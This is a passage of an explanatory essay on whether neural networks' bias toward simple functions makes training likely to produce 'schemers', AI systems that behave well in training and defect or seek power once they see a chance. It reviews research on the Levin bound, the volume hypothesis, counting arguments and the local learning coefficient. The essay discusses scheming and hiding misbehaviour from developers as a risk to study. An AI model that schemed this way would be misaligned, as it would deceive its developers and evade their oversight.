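P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The training data therefore eliminate the functions that fail and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. If two functions both fit the data and one was a thousand times more likely than the other under random weights, it remains a thousand times more likely.

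To compare this with real training, they averaged over many training sets. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting m random examples. With an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, that is about 0.1%. To predict how often training should end at each level of complexity, they grouped rules by complexity and multiplied each group's prior probability by the average of this chance for its five most accurate rules.

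They checked the prediction against networks trained with a variant of SGD, using 1,000 different starting points and training sets. The prediction captured the main trends for three targets of differing complexity, several training set sizes, and both values of σ. Using the single most accurate rule in each group, or the best 50, made little difference. The test only concerns the spread of complexities, so it doesn't show that the method can predict which rule a run will find.

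Larger image-recognition networks behaved similarly. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), networks with larger σ did worse on new images. The researchers also corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the pattern to learn more complex. This shrank the advantage of the networks with a stronger preference for simple functions. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is only that their results resemble those from the small case.

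Both kinds of experiment concern *functions*, meaning complete tables of outputs. A saint and a schemer that behave identically in training are like two rules that agree on the 64 training inputs and differ on some of the others. The prior favours whichever has the simpler table. A simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple table, at least when simplicity is measured by Lempel-Ziv compression. A schemer's behaviour could look irregular even though a short program generates it, just as the digits of pi do.

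### What the bound rules out

The theory behind these experiments gives an upper limit on the probability of a function:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the measure of complexity but not on f. Carlsmith calls this kind of result the Levin bound. He worries that it may hold for any distribution, in which case we would learn nothing from it about neural networks in particular.

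He is largely right about the bound itself. The code for horse races in the last section gave an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. If a short program can describe a distribution over functions, then that program and the codeword for f together form a program that outputs f. So K(f) is at most −log₂ P(f) plus the short program's length. Rearranging gives the bound, with a = 1 and b roughly equal to that length.

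Even a uniform distribution satisfies the bound. Each of the 2¹²⁸ Boolean rules then has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and no rule has a complexity much above 128, because a program can always print a 128-bit string by quoting it. A distribution that always produces one rule of complexity 120 also satisfies the bound, but only if b is about 120, and the bound is then too loose to exclude anything of interest.

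The bound prevents a network with a short description from giving a high probability to any particular complex function, but it doesn't require simple functions to be common. The experiments show that simple rules come up often in some networks and less often in others. The σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks are about equally easy to describe, so the theorem gives them nearly the same limit, yet one learned simple targets far better than the other.

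The measurements also lend some support to the assumption that each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, but they cover only 128-bit tables and one compression method. Nobody has shown that an extra bit in the description of a *goal* has the same effect.

### The volume of good solutions

Each function f that a network can compute corresponds to a set of possible weight settings. P(f) is the volume of that set, weighted by how likely the initial weights are to fall in each part of it. According to the volume hypothesis, training finds solutions that work on new data because, among all the weights that fit the training data, those solutions take up much more volume than the others.

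The most direct test of this is Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. If SGD is just a faster way of doing the same thing, the two methods should produce similar networks.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis from weaker ones. In the strong form, the chance of ending at any setting of the weights depends only on its prior probability and its training loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. There is a method that samples exactly this way, but it would take unrealistically long to explore the space. SGD would also take too long, and it fails to visit points in the right proportions even within a single low-loss region.

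They find a weaker form reasonable, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the size of the whole region. On this view, the architecture makes simple functions abundant, and the optimizer only has to reach regions in proportion to their size. As they predicted, overfitted networks, which fitted the training data but did badly on new data, occupied smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised.

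Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would produce nearly the same behaviour as Pythia 31M, a very small language model, with a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. A 20-bit difference between two goals would be one part in 60 million of this total.

Earlier direct tests of the volume hypothesis seemed to conflict. One group ran Guess and Check with at most 32 training examples and got networks that generalised worse than those SGD found. Another, using methods from molecular physics and much more data, found that typical solutions often generalised as well as SGD's or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference.

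They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of solutions is the number of solutions in it. There are too many to count one by one, so they used a random walk through the possible weights to keep a running estimate of how many settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy. They steered the walk away from combinations it had already visited often. Once it visited all combinations about equally, the strength of the steering showed how common each one was. Some of these calculations took more than three weeks.

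The table gives results for the smallest of the three networks. "Typical solution" is the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. Like MNIST, it has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%.

| Data | Training images | Typical solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
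| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Volume alone therefore typically yields solutions that do much better than guessing. Gradient descent does better still, especially when there is little training data. The gap between gradient descent and typical solutions usually shrank as the training set grew, though in a few cases it widened slightly between 300 and 600 images. It is unknown whether the gap would vanish in a large modern network, because the networks tested were small and had unusual weights.

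Pakman and colleagues regard the larger volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a rival explanation. Saying that good solutions fill more of the space nearly restates that random solutions tend to be good, and which solutions are good depends on data outside the training set. But a preference for simple functions is a property of the network that one can define before choosing a task.

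By the same reasoning, a simpler target function could take less data to learn. If random weights compute the target function with probability p, Guess and Check needs about 1/p attempts on average to find it. This amounts to choosing from about 1/p candidates, and in classical learning theory the number of examples needed to choose reliably grows with log(1/p). When p is 2⁻ᴷ, that number grows in proportion to K.

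### Tasks on which the preference does harm

A preference for simple functions helps only if the right function is simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for practical tasks where the right function isn't simple. They had a computer search for activation functions that would improve accuracy on unseen data, and compared the results with ReLU, a standard activation function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

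The search found little to improve for image recognition. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a function very close to a smooth variant already in wide use. But the new functions let networks learn sharper patterns and do better on many of 16 datasets of tables, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer. They also helped when networks had to predict a number instead of a category, and on arithmetic-like tasks. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single activation function that the search had tuned on all 22 averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

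Another experiment is more relevant to goals because the training data did not determine what the network should learn. Each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to give the right label. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, the simpler half, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. With a different activation function, the network relied more on the photograph.

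What counts as simple for a network depends partly on design choices such as its activation function, as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Teney and colleagues attribute the preference for simple functions mainly to the architecture and argue that SGD doesn't make it inevitable. Researchers settled on ReLU and similar activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks. Other work has found simplicity bias in language models, but those models use different components, and an activation function's success on images doesn't show which goals would be simple for a language model.

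### The dispute over overfitting

*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. In the case of scheming, the Xs are schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalises has to give specific answers on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any answers there. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

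Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong nearly everywhere else. Yet the network generalised. Networks can represent functions that fit the training data and fail on other data, so an inability to represent them does not explain this result. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, and their weights were often close to those of a network that scored 98.5%.

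Hubinger's main objection was that the parody counts functions when it should count the algorithms that compute them, since many algorithms can compute the same function. Suppose that every program is 1,000 bits long and may contain bits it never uses. A rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs carry out that rule. A program that needs 600 bits to memorise the training data has only 400 left for everything else, including its answers to new inputs, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ such programs. Programs that carry out the rule therefore outnumber those that memorise the data by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰. Hubinger concludes that a proper counting argument predicts generalisation, and that the parody therefore does not refute the argument's use for schemers.

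Belrose answered that theorems about program length don't apply to neural networks, because SGD doesn't search over programs of varying length. It adjusts the parameters of a calculation whose structure, size and running time the designers have already fixed. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, as in the example above. He said he would happily count settings of a real network's weights instead, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it effectively. He also said he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely.

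The experiments with random weights support part of each position. Mingard and colleagues' network has a fixed size and still produces simple functions far more often than complex ones, so a fixed structure does not rule out the effect Hubinger describes. But they had to measure this bias, and it changed greatly with σ. Counting padded programs would not have predicted how strong the bias is in a given network or how it changes when a designer replaces ReLU. Belrose later supported a form of the volume hypothesis in her paper with Scherlis.

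Hubinger's earlier talk is harder to defend as a count of algorithms. He counted one saint (in his terms, a copy of God) and many schemers (Pascals). Alex Turner, another researcher, objected that an enormous number of weight settings produce the same saint. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a high level in a talk. If many weight settings produce each saint and each schemer, the comparison depends on how many weights each leaves free, and nobody has estimated that.

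Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument. An overfitted network could give the same answer to every new input, which is very simple, so training should prefer it. Carlsmith found this unconvincing, because a function that follows the data during training and then switches to something quite different doesn't seem simple as a whole. His objection also counts against the simplicity argument for scheming, because a schemer behaves one way in training and may behave very differently once it sees a chance to take power. Belrose and Pope similarly say that networks prefer functions whose output changes little as the input changes, while a schemer must respond dramatically to subtle cues. Someone who thinks schemers are simple can reply that one unchanging goal produces both kinds of behaviour, but that makes the algorithm simple, not necessarily the table of outputs, which is what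 the experiments measured.

Carlsmith argued more modestly that SGD's avoidance of overfitting is evidence about schemers only if whatever steers it away from overfitted networks also steers it away from schemers. By analogy, suppose all we know about Bob is that he lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones. It seems reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he played golf last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shows that counting can mislead but reveals little about his taste in food.

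Belrose and Pope thought training does favour simple functions, because deep learning would have no economic use if it weren't strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want". A commenter objected that the biases probably have nothing to do with what people want. Developers have learned to anticipate the biases, and when a network generalises badly, they collect different data and try again. That process works when the bad behaviour is visible, but a schemer would try to hide it.

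### How much the route matters

All of this treats the final network as a draw from the possible solutions. If training is strongly path-dependent, chance events early on could determine the result, and the simplicity of the finished network would matter less.

Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that, for small networks, the path training takes has little effect on average on which function it finds. They also cite an earlier comparison, across many datasets and architectures, in which SGD found functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling. Individual runs still varied widely. The same network, trained on the same 64 inputs from 1,000 starting points, learned many different rules. The prior predicts only how likely each rule is, so it offers limited reassurance to a developer who trains one large model once.

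Pakman and colleagues' gap of 9 to 30 points shows that gradient methods do more than sample by volume. An optimizer could produce this gap without path dependence if it had a consistent bias that led to the same solution whatever path training took. The variation between runs is stronger evidence of path dependence. With 300 MNIST images, gradient descent on the whole training set gave accuracies of 83.2 ± 0.8%, while SGD, which used 30 images at a time, gave 78.3 ± 8.0%.

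The length of training can also matter. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that were half digit and half photograph. The networks' reliance on each half changed during training, and with enough steps they relied mainly on the simple half, whichever activation function they had. Some networks trained on arithmetic tasks memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule only much later. A preference for simplicity may therefore describe the eventual result of training better than it describes the network when developers stop.

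Two further reasons for caution apply to large language models. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in these models probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. Developers also usually train these models in stages. A later stage, such as training a model to be helpful, starts from weights that already contain a lot of knowledge, so the functions that are common under random weights may not be the easiest to reach. Carlsmith is sceptical of predicting a model's goals without considering the path SGD takes.

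### Why goals may be different

People usually defend Occam's razor by saying that patterns in the world tend to be simple. That would explain why a preference for simple functions works so well at prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this explanation relies on an assumption about the world. The classical argument for choosing a simple *class* of models needs no such assumption, because it only guarantees that training performance will be a good indication of performance on new data.

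Carlsmith doubted that this argument extends to goals, because there may be no true goal to find. When a network predicts the next word of a new text, there is a right answer, and developers keep the architectures that find it more often. Over the years, this selects for networks whose inductive biases match the patterns in the data. No similar process selects among gold coins, reward and paperclips as goals if all of them lead a network to behave equally well in training. So the fact that simple functions predict well is not evidence that networks will have simple goals.

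A preference for simple functions could still affect a network's goals, even if simpler goals are no more useful. Mingard and colleagues found this preference in random, untrained networks, so it does not depend on having a truth to discover. If it comes from the way weights determine functions, it could influence anything the weights encode, including goals. It would favour schemers only if a simpler goal left more of the weights free to vary, and if this effect showed up in a trained network, whose knowledge and skills take up nearly all of its complexity.

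## Measuring the complexity of a trained network from its weights

If a simpler goal makes a network more likely by leaving more of its weights free to vary, then a measure of simplicity should capture that freedom. The local learning coefficient, λ, does this, unlike a count of the weights. Prequential coding is another alternative to counting.

### The room around a solution

λ comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameters can give identical outputs. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual trained networks. Suppose training has reached weights w* at which the loss is lower than, or equal to, the loss anywhere nearby. Now take all the nearby weights whose loss is higher by less than a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill.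 As ε shrinks, this volume usually shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Halving the tolerance divides the volume of good-enough weights by 2^λ, so specifying such weights takes λ more bits. A solution with a lower λ loses a smaller fraction of this volume as the tolerance shrinks, so it counts as simpler.

With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the weights with loss below the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and λ is only ¼. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller divides the first area by 16 but only halves the second.

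Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives an easier rule for finding λ in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). If the loss near a solution looks like a sum of k squares, λ is k/2. For example, if a network has ten weights and its loss depends in this way on only eight of them, λ is 4, and the other two weights can change without affecting the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in this theory a simpler solution is one with a smaller λ, which need not have fewer parameters.

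λ is the rate at which the volume shrinks, whereas Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume itself. It also depends on the data that define the loss. Weights that matter only in situations absent from those data can change without raising the loss, so they add nothing to λ.

### Trading simplicity against loss

Imagine a Bayesian learner that starts with some probability on every setting of the weights and updates on n training examples. The probability that it ends up near a given solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the solution's free energy:

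F ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the solution's average loss per example. The solution with the lowest F is preferred. With more data, the penalty for errors grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for complexity grows only in proportion to log n.

Suppose solution A has a λ of 10 and solution B has a λ of 40, but A's loss is higher by 0.01. The error term is then 0.01n larger for A, and the complexity term is 30 ln n larger for B.

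| Examples | A's extra cost for errors | B's extra cost for complexity | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 207 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | A |
| 31,000 | 310 | 310 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | B |

B becomes more probable than A when n/ln n reaches 30/0.01 = 3,000, at about 31,000 examples. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. At 10,000 examples, A is more than 10⁷⁶ times as probable as B, and at 100,000, B is more probable than A by an even larger factor.

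The simplicity argument compares solutions that do equally well in training. Their loss terms cancel, so the learner favors the one with the lower λ, as *Patterning* (2026) notes. A solution whose λ is lower by d becomes about n^d times as probable as the other. With a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one, and more data of the same kind increase those odds. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n, including the probabilities the learner started with. These terms could matter when the difference in λ is small.

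### Estimating λ in a real network

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by perturbing the weights and recording how much the loss rises, because nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with billions of dimensions. Each step moves the weights slightly down the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by n/ln n, where n is the number of examples. With 31,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 would give an estimate of 30.

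The method was accurate when tested on simplified networks with up to 100 million weights, for which mathematicians know the exact λ. For a large language model, the exact λ is not known, so the estimate can't be checked this way. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees the random walk has run long enough, and that tuning it can take a lot of computation.

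Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked λ in a different way in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They compressed language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, and measured how much compression each could take before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ generally tolerated less compression. When the researchers compressed models by storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. They also proved that, under certain conditions, n examples can be sent in a code whose overhead is about λ ln n, mostly used to describe the weights precisely enough for that many examples. λ therefore corresponds to a description length in a language that the architecture defines.

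The free energy formula is exact for Bayesian learning with enough data, but developers train networks with SGD. When Lau and colleagues trained image networks with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, λ was lower and accuracy on new images was higher, even though most of the networks had reached a training loss of almost zero. This supports the idea that SGD can favour simplicity even when it doesn't lower training loss. λ therefore also depends on training choices that do not appear in the formula. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that, in networks with very many weights, the formula can be badly wrong for any realistic amount of data.

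### Simple policies that earn less

Goals matter most in networks that act, and developers often train those by reinforcement learning, which supplies rewards instead of right answers. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to this case. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its regret, G, is the amount by which its average reward falls short of the best possible. They consider an idealised learner for which a policy's probability falls exponentially with its regret, and prove that its free energy is

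F ≈ nG + λ ln n

where n is now the number of episodes. The theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average reward available from its starting point. This is true, for example, if actions have fully predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. Policies that are only locally optimal have to meet a further technical condition.

As in the example of A and B, a simple policy with high regret can be favored at first and later replaced by a complex policy with low regret. Elliott and colleagues predicted that ordinary training would follow the same order, with λ jumping whenever regret dropped.

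They tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The longer the mouse took to find the cheese, the smaller its reward. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate regret exactly. The table gives their average estimates of λ for 25 networks.

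| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Networks stayed at one stage for a long time and then changed quickly, with λ rising sharply as regret fell. With some other settings, they skipped the second stage. Late in the third stage, λ slowly declined while the policy stayed much the same, which suggests SGD was finding simpler ways to represent it. Two networks with the same behaviour can therefore have different values of λ, as the simplicity argument requires.

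The order of the stages fits the prediction, but the evidence comes from one small environment, and how the idealised learner relates to SGD is still an open problem.

A developer who stopped training at the second stage would have a mouse that pursues the corner, although the reward was for cheese. It would be natural to see this mouse as a rough draft of a cheese-seeker that needs more practice. On Elliott and colleagues' account, it may instead be following a different algorithm, which is winning because it is simpler. The learner prefers a policy with the wrong goal if

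(λ of the intended policy − λ of the wrong one) > (n / ln n) × (extra regret of the wrong one)

They suggest that power-seeking could arise this way. Acquiring resources helps in many environments, so it might be simpler for a network to learn to do that everywhere than to learn a separate policy for each. They did not test this.

Seeking the corner earns the mouse less reward than seeking the cheese, so enough training eliminates it. A schemer that performs perfectly in training has no extra regret, so the right-hand side stays at zero however long training lasts, and even a slightly lower λ is enough to favor the schemer. A harmless version of this happens in the grid when the cheese is always in the corner. Both goals then earn the same reward, and networks learn to seek the corner. Moving the cheese during training corrects the mouse, but a similar change would not correct a schemer,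 because it would still perform perfectly. Nobody has measured whether schemers have a lower λ than saints.

### The cost of learning as the data arrive

Prequential coding measures simplicity by how quickly a network learns. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of pictures and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. Before the sender transmits each label, both of them train a network on the labels sent so far. The sender then encodes the next label using that network's predictions, so a label to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The total cost is

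L_preq = −log₂ p₁(y₁ | x₁) − log₂ p₂(y₂ | x₂) − … − log₂ p_N(y_N | x_N)

where x is a picture, y is its label, and each pᵢ comes from a network trained on the first i − 1 examples.

The early labels take more bits to send because the network cannot yet predict them well. By the end, the receiver can train the same final network as the sender without having received any weights. The total number of bits sent, minus the number the final network would have needed for the same labels, is an estimate of that network's description length. On a graph of bits per label, this difference is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

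Unlike the free energy formula, this method uses the actual training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) considers it particularly suitable for fine-tuning, where the number of parameters is a poor guide to complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the estimate useful but not rigorous. Later that year, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that the extra bits put an upper limit on a description length for the trained weights. However, that length is relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces, so weights that training often produces get short descriptions. This is close to Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. To predict what training will favour, one first has to measure separately how many bits each solution takes.

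Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, did this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether the digit was at least 5. In their first scenario the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour, which is easier to learn, was right 75% of the time. Each rule has a fixed cost for learning it and a further cost for every label it fails to predict with certainty:

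total cost = description length of the rule + N × average bits per label

For illustration, suppose the colour rule takes 20 bits to learn and 0.8 bits per label, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits to learn and none per label. The colour rule takes fewer bits in total below 1,225 examples, and the shape rule takes fewer above that.

Marty and colleagues estimated the fixed description length for each feature by training networks on data in which they had scrambled every other feature. They used these estimates to calculate the amount of data at which networks should switch from one feature to another. They then trained ordinary networks on data sets of different sizes and scrambled one feature at a time in the test pictures to see which one each network used. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and shape when they had more.

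In the second scenario, extra data did harm. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted them correctly only 85% of the time. Colour helped only in combination with a pattern of pixels along the edge of the picture, which indicated how to interpret the colour. To use this combination, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to colour and the patterns once they had enough. This rule predicted the training labels better than shape did, but would fail on pictures with unfamiliar patterns.

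Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Making colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding patterns to memorise delayed the second. The main discrepancy was that real networks shifted gradually from one feature to the other, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The networks were very small, with two hidden layers, because the method requires retraining from scratch at every data set size.

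The simplest rule was thus favored only while data were scarce. Predicting a network's goal from simplicity therefore requires knowing how much data bears on the choice and how much accuracy each goal sacrifices. If two goals lead to equally good predictions, the simpler one remains favored however much data is added. But which goal is simpler for the network can depend on earlier training. Marty and colleagues suggest that complex solutions add less complexity after pretraining because the network has already absorbed much of the structure they need.

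### Bushnaq's link to program length

The simplicity argument usually compares the lengths of programs, while λ and prequential coding both depend on the network. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tried to connect the two. A Bayesian learner that considers all programs up to some length has a well-known guarantee. Its total prediction error is at most the error of any program in the set plus that program's length in bits. Bushnaq derived a counterpart for a Bayesian learner that considers all the weights of a neural network. For N yes-or-no questions and any weights w*,

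total error of the learner ≤ C + Nε + total error of w*

C takes the place of program length. It is −log₂ of the share of all allowed weights whose outputs match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. If that share is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, C is 100 bits. The bound holds because the learner gives those weights a share of 2^(−C) from the start, so in total it can do at most C bits worse than they do.

λ concerns the average loss on data like those in training. Bushnaq's C requires agreement on every input, so the bound still holds if the questions change completely after training. This makes it attractive for safety, because a saint and a schemer differ mainly outside training. But the bound assumes that the learner goes on receiving correct answers and updating on them. It also limits only the total error, and one disastrous answer might cost just a few bits. C may be enormous, too, judging by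 the similar quantity that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for a very small language model.

Equating C with program length would take two claims beyond the bound, both of which Bushnaq states as conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs can do nearly as well as one using networks, though its program must also describe the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a program can simulate a network. The second is that a learner using networks can do nearly as well as one using programs, which requires a network that can simulate a general-purpose computer. Bushnaq thinks this is false for many architectures. It might hold for transformers (the usual design for language models) that write out intermediate steps, but proving it turned out to be difficult, partly because unused weights tend to interfere with the simulation.

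If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing programming languages, and the added constant would pose the same problem. This argument also assumes Bayesian learning from a uniform prior over weights, which is not how anyone trains a language model.

### Skalse's criticism

λ belongs to a function *together with* an architecture. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that it therefore cannot explain why neural networks do well on new data. The theory does include a theorem about new data, in which a Bayesian learner's expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum is about λ/n. But the theorem covers any model that meets its assumptions, including models that generalise badly from small data sets.

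Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits curves of up to the fourth degree. One parameter sets the constant term, the product of two others sets the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. You can change five numbers in many ways without changing their product, so Skalse concluded that a complicated curve would have a lower λ than a simpler one through the same point. He therefore expected the learner to favor the complicated curve.

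Murfet replied that he was not sure λ came out that way in this example, but agreed that one could build a learner in which it did. He did not see this as a defect, because λ measures how much it takes to refine nearly correct weights in a particular model and was never meant to match program length. He distinguished the question of how models with more parameters than they need *can* generalise from the question of why neural networks in particular *do* generalise. He thought the theory was close to answering the first question but far from the second, and Skalse said that this was exactly the criticism.

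Another commenter compared the architecture to the universal machine in Kolmogorov complexity. The commenter argued that one can rig either of them, but that what matters is the difference in complexity between two solutions on the same system. This helps less than it seems to, because the choice of machine also affects that difference. Machine V's built-in command for one goal reversed which of two goals was simpler.

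A better reason to expect λ to track ordinary simplicity in neural networks is that spare units lower it. Suppose a function needs three units and the network has four. The spare unit can duplicate one of the others and split that unit's outgoing weights with it in any proportion, or it can have no effect on the output and take any incoming weights. A function that needs all four units lacks these free directions, so its λ is higher. Skalse accepted that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks and that the polynomial example was pathological, but attributed the link to the way networks map weights to functions, which is the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured with random weights.

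For the argument about scheming, this means that nobody can infer a low λ from the fact that "make paperclips" is a short phrase.

### A score for the whole network

Even a perfect estimate of λ would reflect everything a network does on its training data, not just its goal. If one network's λ were five million and another's were lower by ten, the difference could come from their goals, how they plan, what they know, or how a schemer checks whether it is safe to defect.

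A goal's contribution to λ may also depend little on its length. If a schemer would behave identically in training whether it wanted paperclips or stamps, the weights that determine which it wants can vary without raising the loss. They add little to λ, even if the goal they encode is long. A saint's goal directly shapes its behaviour in training, so the weights that encode it can vary less without raising the loss. This would favour schemers, though not for the reason Hubinger gave, and the schemer's additional reasoning could cancel the advantage.

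Prequential coding has the same limitation. A saint and a schemer give the same answers throughout training, so the training data yield the same total code length whichever one emerges. Marty and colleagues could measure the complexity of colour because they could make pictures in which only colour predicted the label.

Researchers can estimate λ for part of a network by perturbing only that part's weights and holding the rest fixed. Elliott and colleagues describe earlier work that used this method to track components of a language model as they took on different roles, and they propose applying it to the layers of networks that choose actions. Applying it to a goal would require knowing which weights encode the goal and whether those weights do anything else.

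## Whether a goal can be separated from the rest of the network

Measuring the complexity of a network's goal requires knowing which part of the network is the goal. Hubinger assumes the network can be divided this way when adding separate bit counts for the world model, the optimization procedure and the goal. Anyone who imagines SGD replacing one goal with another while leaving the network's knowledge and skills unchanged makes the same assumption.

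### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In the section *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls goal-directedness clean if the network's cognition divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The slot holds the goal, and the engine is everything the network uses to pursue it, such as its world model and its ability to work out means to an end. If SGD puts a new goal in the slot, the engine pursues it as competently as the old one. Goal-directedness is messy if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations set off. Goals are then hard to tell apart from beliefs or skills.

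Carlsmith says the distinction isn't fully clear to him and treats it as a spectrum, with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason out how to do a task they have never seen, which suggests a general-purpose engine. But they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without deciding to. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though those instincts would misfire in cryptocurrency trading. Varied tasks favour explicit reasoning, while pressure to be quick at a narrow range of tasks favours heuristics. Carlsmith therefore thinks even somewhat superhuman systems may remain partly messy.

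In a clean network, the goal's complexity is the number of bits in the slot, in whatever format the engine reads. Two networks with the same engine then differ in total complexity only by the difference in the lengths of their slots, as the simplicity argument requires.

A messy network has no separate part that holds its goal, so it is unclear what to measure. Suppose 1,000 learned rules guide a network that collects gold coins, and 300 of them involve coins. One rule makes the network turn towards anything round and yellow, and another makes it check corners, where coins often lie. "The complexity of the goal" might mean the length of the phrase "collect gold coins". That phrase describes the behaviour well, but it is an observer's summary, and SGD adjusts the rules. It might instead mean the complexity of all 300 rules, but those include knowledge of where coins lie and skill at spotting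 them. One could also find the most similar network that collects cupcakes and count the bits by which the two differ. "Collect cupcakes" is about as short as "collect gold coins", yet the change might involve rewriting hundreds of rules, many of which have as much to do with perception as with the goal.

### One policy, three goals

If nobody can find the goal inside a network, one might try to infer it from behaviour, by looking for the simplest combination of a goal and a way of pursuing it that accounts for everything the network does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this method as a way for machines to learn what humans want, and found that it fails.

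They describe an agent's behaviour as a policy, π, which assigns an action to every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is anything that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A pair of planner and reward is compatible with the policy if

p(R) = π

If an observer already knows an agent's whole policy, watching the agent for longer can't help them identify its reward function. For any policy and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that policy from that reward function, so the policy alone can't show which reward function the agent has.

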